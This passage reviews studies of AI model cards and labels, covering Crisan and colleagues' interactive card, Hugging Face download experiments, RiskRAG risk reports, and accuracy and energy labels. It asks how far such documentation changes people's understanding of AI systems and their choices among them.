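When Crisan and colleagues showed a real model card to 20 non-expert analysts, eight could not correctly say what the model did. Later experiments recorded which AI systems people chose. Short labels clearly changed those choices, but there is much weaker evidence that full model cards do.

### A static card and an interactive one

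Crisan and colleagues began with ten experts in AI ethics, auditing, language technology and model development. The experts looked at a standard model card, a report on how a model performed for different subgroups, and a mock-up of an interactive card built from presentation slides. All three described the same sentiment analysis model, which judges whether a piece of text is positive or negative.

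All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the documents or know how to act on them. Experts could misread them too. One at first thought the model did well for a particular subgroup, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the figure was based on. Many objected to a passage on ethics that described the training data as "fairly neutral". One called it a "cop-out" to admit to some bias somewhere without giving details.

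The team used this advice to build a working interactive card and tried it with the 20 analysts, whose jobs ranged from project manager to data engineer. Half of them programmed at least weekly, and the rest rarely or never. In an hour-long session, each analyst explored the model's existing card on Hugging Face while thinking aloud, watched a demonstration of the interactive card, and then explored it.

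The interactive card opened with a short summary in plain language and hid technical details until the reader asked for them. Charts showed how well the model performed overall and on subgroups of the data related to characteristics such as race and gender. Readers could also test the model themselves:

- They could type a sentence, see the model's prediction and contest it.
- They could define a new subgroup and compare the model's performance on it with the others.
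- They could upload their own data.
- They could try ready-made sentences that expressed mixed feelings or mentioned sensitive characteristics.

A warning appeared when a subgroup had too few examples to give a reliable figure.

### What the analysts understood

Of the eight people who didn't answer correctly after reading the static card, four knew the model classified text but not that it sorted text into positive and negative. Two thought the general language model it was built on also did sentiment analysis, one mistook the training data for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of the people who answered correctly were unsure of their answers. This card was harder than some because readers had to combine information about the general model and the version adapted for sentiment. But someone who doesn't know what a model does can't judge whether it suits a task.

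Eighteen people found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Sixteen credited its visual and interactive elements, 15 the chance to add examples, 13 the layout and six the language. Four said the text, charts and options together were too much.

It did less to make people think about ethics. Only four people said the ready-made examples could stimulate discussion, and most preferred to test their own sentences. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another pointed out that machine learning practitioners may read "bias" as a technical term unrelated to discrimination. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would give readers a false sense of security.

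Boyd's participants raised more ethical issues than this, but her task involved hidden cameras and suspected thieves. The risks of sorting sentences into positive and negative are hard to see without a specific use in mind, such as screening complaints from customers who write in different dialects. A card for a general model can't describe every use, so its ethics section may seem abstract even to a careful reader.

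### How far the comparison can be trusted

All participants saw the static card first and spent part of the session working out what the model did before they saw the interactive card for the same model. That would have made any second document easier to follow. The researchers also demonstrated the interactive card, which they had built themselves, before asking participants what they thought of it, so some may have given polite answers.

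The paper doesn't report how many people could correctly describe the model after using the interactive card. A fairer test would show half the participants the interactive card first, without a demonstration, and ask everyone to explain the model after seeing only one card. The 15 people who said they would use the card were predicting their own behavior. One analyst said they lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds when information is hard to find, and people at work have no researcher waiting for them to continue.

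Crisan and colleagues hope that interactive model cards will encourage what they call productive skepticism, which means being neither too trusting of a model nor too dismissive of it. A reader with this attitude tries difficult sentences, looks for groups on which the model does badly, and then decides how much to rely on it. One analyst liked being able to check whether the model worked instead of taking the developer's word for it.

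The study did not measure whether people's trust matched the model's quality. A few quick tests could easily make them too trusting, because a model that gets one sentence in ten wrong will still get five in a row right about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The card included a warning about small subgroups, but the sentences readers typed in were an even smaller sample.

### Plain language or interactivity

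Crisan and colleagues changed the wording, layout, warnings and interactive features at the same time, so their comparison can't separate the effects. A company improving its model cards would want to know which changes helped, because rewriting a summary takes an afternoon, while an interactive card needs software and ongoing maintenance.

Their interviews suggest that much of the new card's benefit came from the simpler changes. Participants preferred it "with or without interactivity" because its information was easier to understand, and the paper concludes that interactivity helped mainly when careful layout, language and visual cues supported it. The static card already had one interactive feature, a box for testing a sentence, but one participant, who may not have noticed it, complained that testing the model meant running it in Python.

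Studies of other documents also suggest that shorter and clearer text helps. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. People who used the card to write an email about the system finished sooner on average, and their emails were better. Some said the card lacked the report's depth, which would matter to anyone who had to check a claim.

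Most of the evidence on documentation for large language models is still about what readers prefer. In a pilot study, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) compared existing documentation with a redesigned card for general, medical and creative models. Participants preferred the new card for understanding a task quickly 93.5% of the time, and chose it as the version they would consult 96.8% of the time. These figures are not definitive evidence of better work, according to the paper.

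*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents the results of AI evaluations in a plain-language mode for regulators and other non-technical readers. One note reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees were generally positive, and one said the cards saved a huge amount of time. Knowing that a test is poorly documented should make a reader more cautious about its result, but the interviews recorded only opinions, so they don't show whether readers made different decisions.

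An experiment could separate the effects of plain language and interactivity by testing four versions of one model card. The original text and a plain-language text would each appear with and without interactive features. Separate groups would each read one version and answer the same questions about the model.

### Adding cards and counting downloads

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied what people did outside the laboratory. In October 2022, fewer than half of the nearly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card, but the models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The developers of a popular model have more reason to write a card, so these figures don't show that cards attract users.

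The team therefore added cards to 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded them in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models that did not get new cards, to see how downloads were changing anyway.

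| Batch | Change in downloads with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second, 16 models | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The first batch shows no effect and the second shows a large one. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by an average of about 12% by this reference's calculation, and nearly all of the rise came from the 16 models in the second batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have reduced downloads of the comparison models as well. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could explain the difference.

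Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely, because a download count doesn't record who read the card or what they built. Clear instructions may attract people who skip the section on limitations. Good warnings can also lower the count when they work. The company with the office door, for example, might read that a face recognition model makes more errors on darker skin and choose another model for that reason.

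More recent data has the same problem. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that popular models on Hugging Face tend to have longer cards with links and code. Twelve of the 18 popular cards it sampled discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. But its main analysis doesn't distinguish long cards that explain a model's limits from other long cards, so it can't show whether users respond to the warnings.

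### Choosing between two models

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, asked people to choose a model and then explain their choice. The RiskRAG tool drafts a risk report from the cards of similar models and records of real AI incidents. The report links each risk to possible uses of the model, ranks the risks and suggests ways to reduce them. The team built it because only 14% of the 450,000 Hugging Face cards they examined mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from other cards.

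In a first study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring, one using the risk sections of an ordinary model card and the other using a RiskRAG report. Most (74%) preferred RiskRAG. The developers rated its coverage of risks 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary card. The difference in how easily they understood the risks was small enough to be due to chance.

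The main study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photographs and between two others for subtitling speech. For each pair, participants made a first choice from brief descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a system labeling a Black couple as gorillas, along with risk information about both models. This information came from ordinary model cards for one pair and from RiskRAG for the other. Finally, they kept or switched their choice and explained why.

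Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG, naming more risks and weighing them more clearly. Media professionals' explanations also scored higher, but not significantly. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations. They counted the risks and remedies in each one, and RiskRAG lists both, so part of the improvement may come from people repeating its report.

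The effect on choices was small. With RiskRAG, 82% of developers and 70% of designers switched models, compared with 76% and 62% with the ordinary cards. These gaps amount to about two developers and three designers. Media professionals did not switch more often with RiskRAG. Most people switched with either document, perhaps because they had just read about an alarming incident and the researchers had invited them to reconsider. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without any risk information, so it can't show how much of the switching was due to the documents.

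The study also can't show whether the new choices were better, because Rao and colleagues paired models of similar quality so that neither was the right answer. They report that people became more cautious with RiskRAG. Developers and media professionals did become less confident after reading the risk information, which might be a sign of productive skepticism, but their confidence did not fall significantly more with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards.

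### Labels at the moment of choice

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment in which some choices were clearly better than others. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer.

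Some participants knew only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was helpful but imperfect because a third of the bad systems were also rated highly. A smaller group saw ratings for both accuracy and data quality, which together identified every good system.

Accuracy labels made people less likely to pick a bad system, whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. They also raised earnings, except when nine were bad. But people with accuracy labels used AI about as often as people without them. When nine systems were bad, people would have earned more on average by deciding alone, yet many kept handing decisions to AI. The group with full information used AI too little. They could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but gave it only 57.7% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

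The labels therefore helped people choose among AI systems but did little to help them decide whether to use one at all. That decision matters for safety because people who read a model card should sometimes choose not to use any model.

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) gave 365 people in the UK a choice between a chatbot with five stars for performance and one with three. A randomly chosen group also saw energy labels like those on household appliances, which rated the five-star chatbot F and the three-star chatbot B. Of the people who saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy labels. The labels increased the odds of choosing it roughly 13-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 27.

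Both chatbots ran on the same model, but participants didn't know this. Among people who saw the energy ratings, those who chose the three-star chatbot reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who chose the other. Klesel and Messer think the low performance rating led people to expect worse answers, although people who choose an efficient chatbot may also differ from those who don't. People acted on the ratings even though they were invented, so a misleading model card could influence readers just as effectively. A change in what people choose is therefore good only if the document is accurate.

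These two experiments give the clearest evidence that written information changes which AI system people choose. But their labels had only one or two ratings each, and people saw them while choosing. A model card may be hundreds of words long, on a page that the reader has to open, and its most important warning may be near the end. Hugging Face or a similar website could test whether these differences matter by showing the main limitation beside the download button for a random half of its models, then asking people who downloaded models from either half what they were building.
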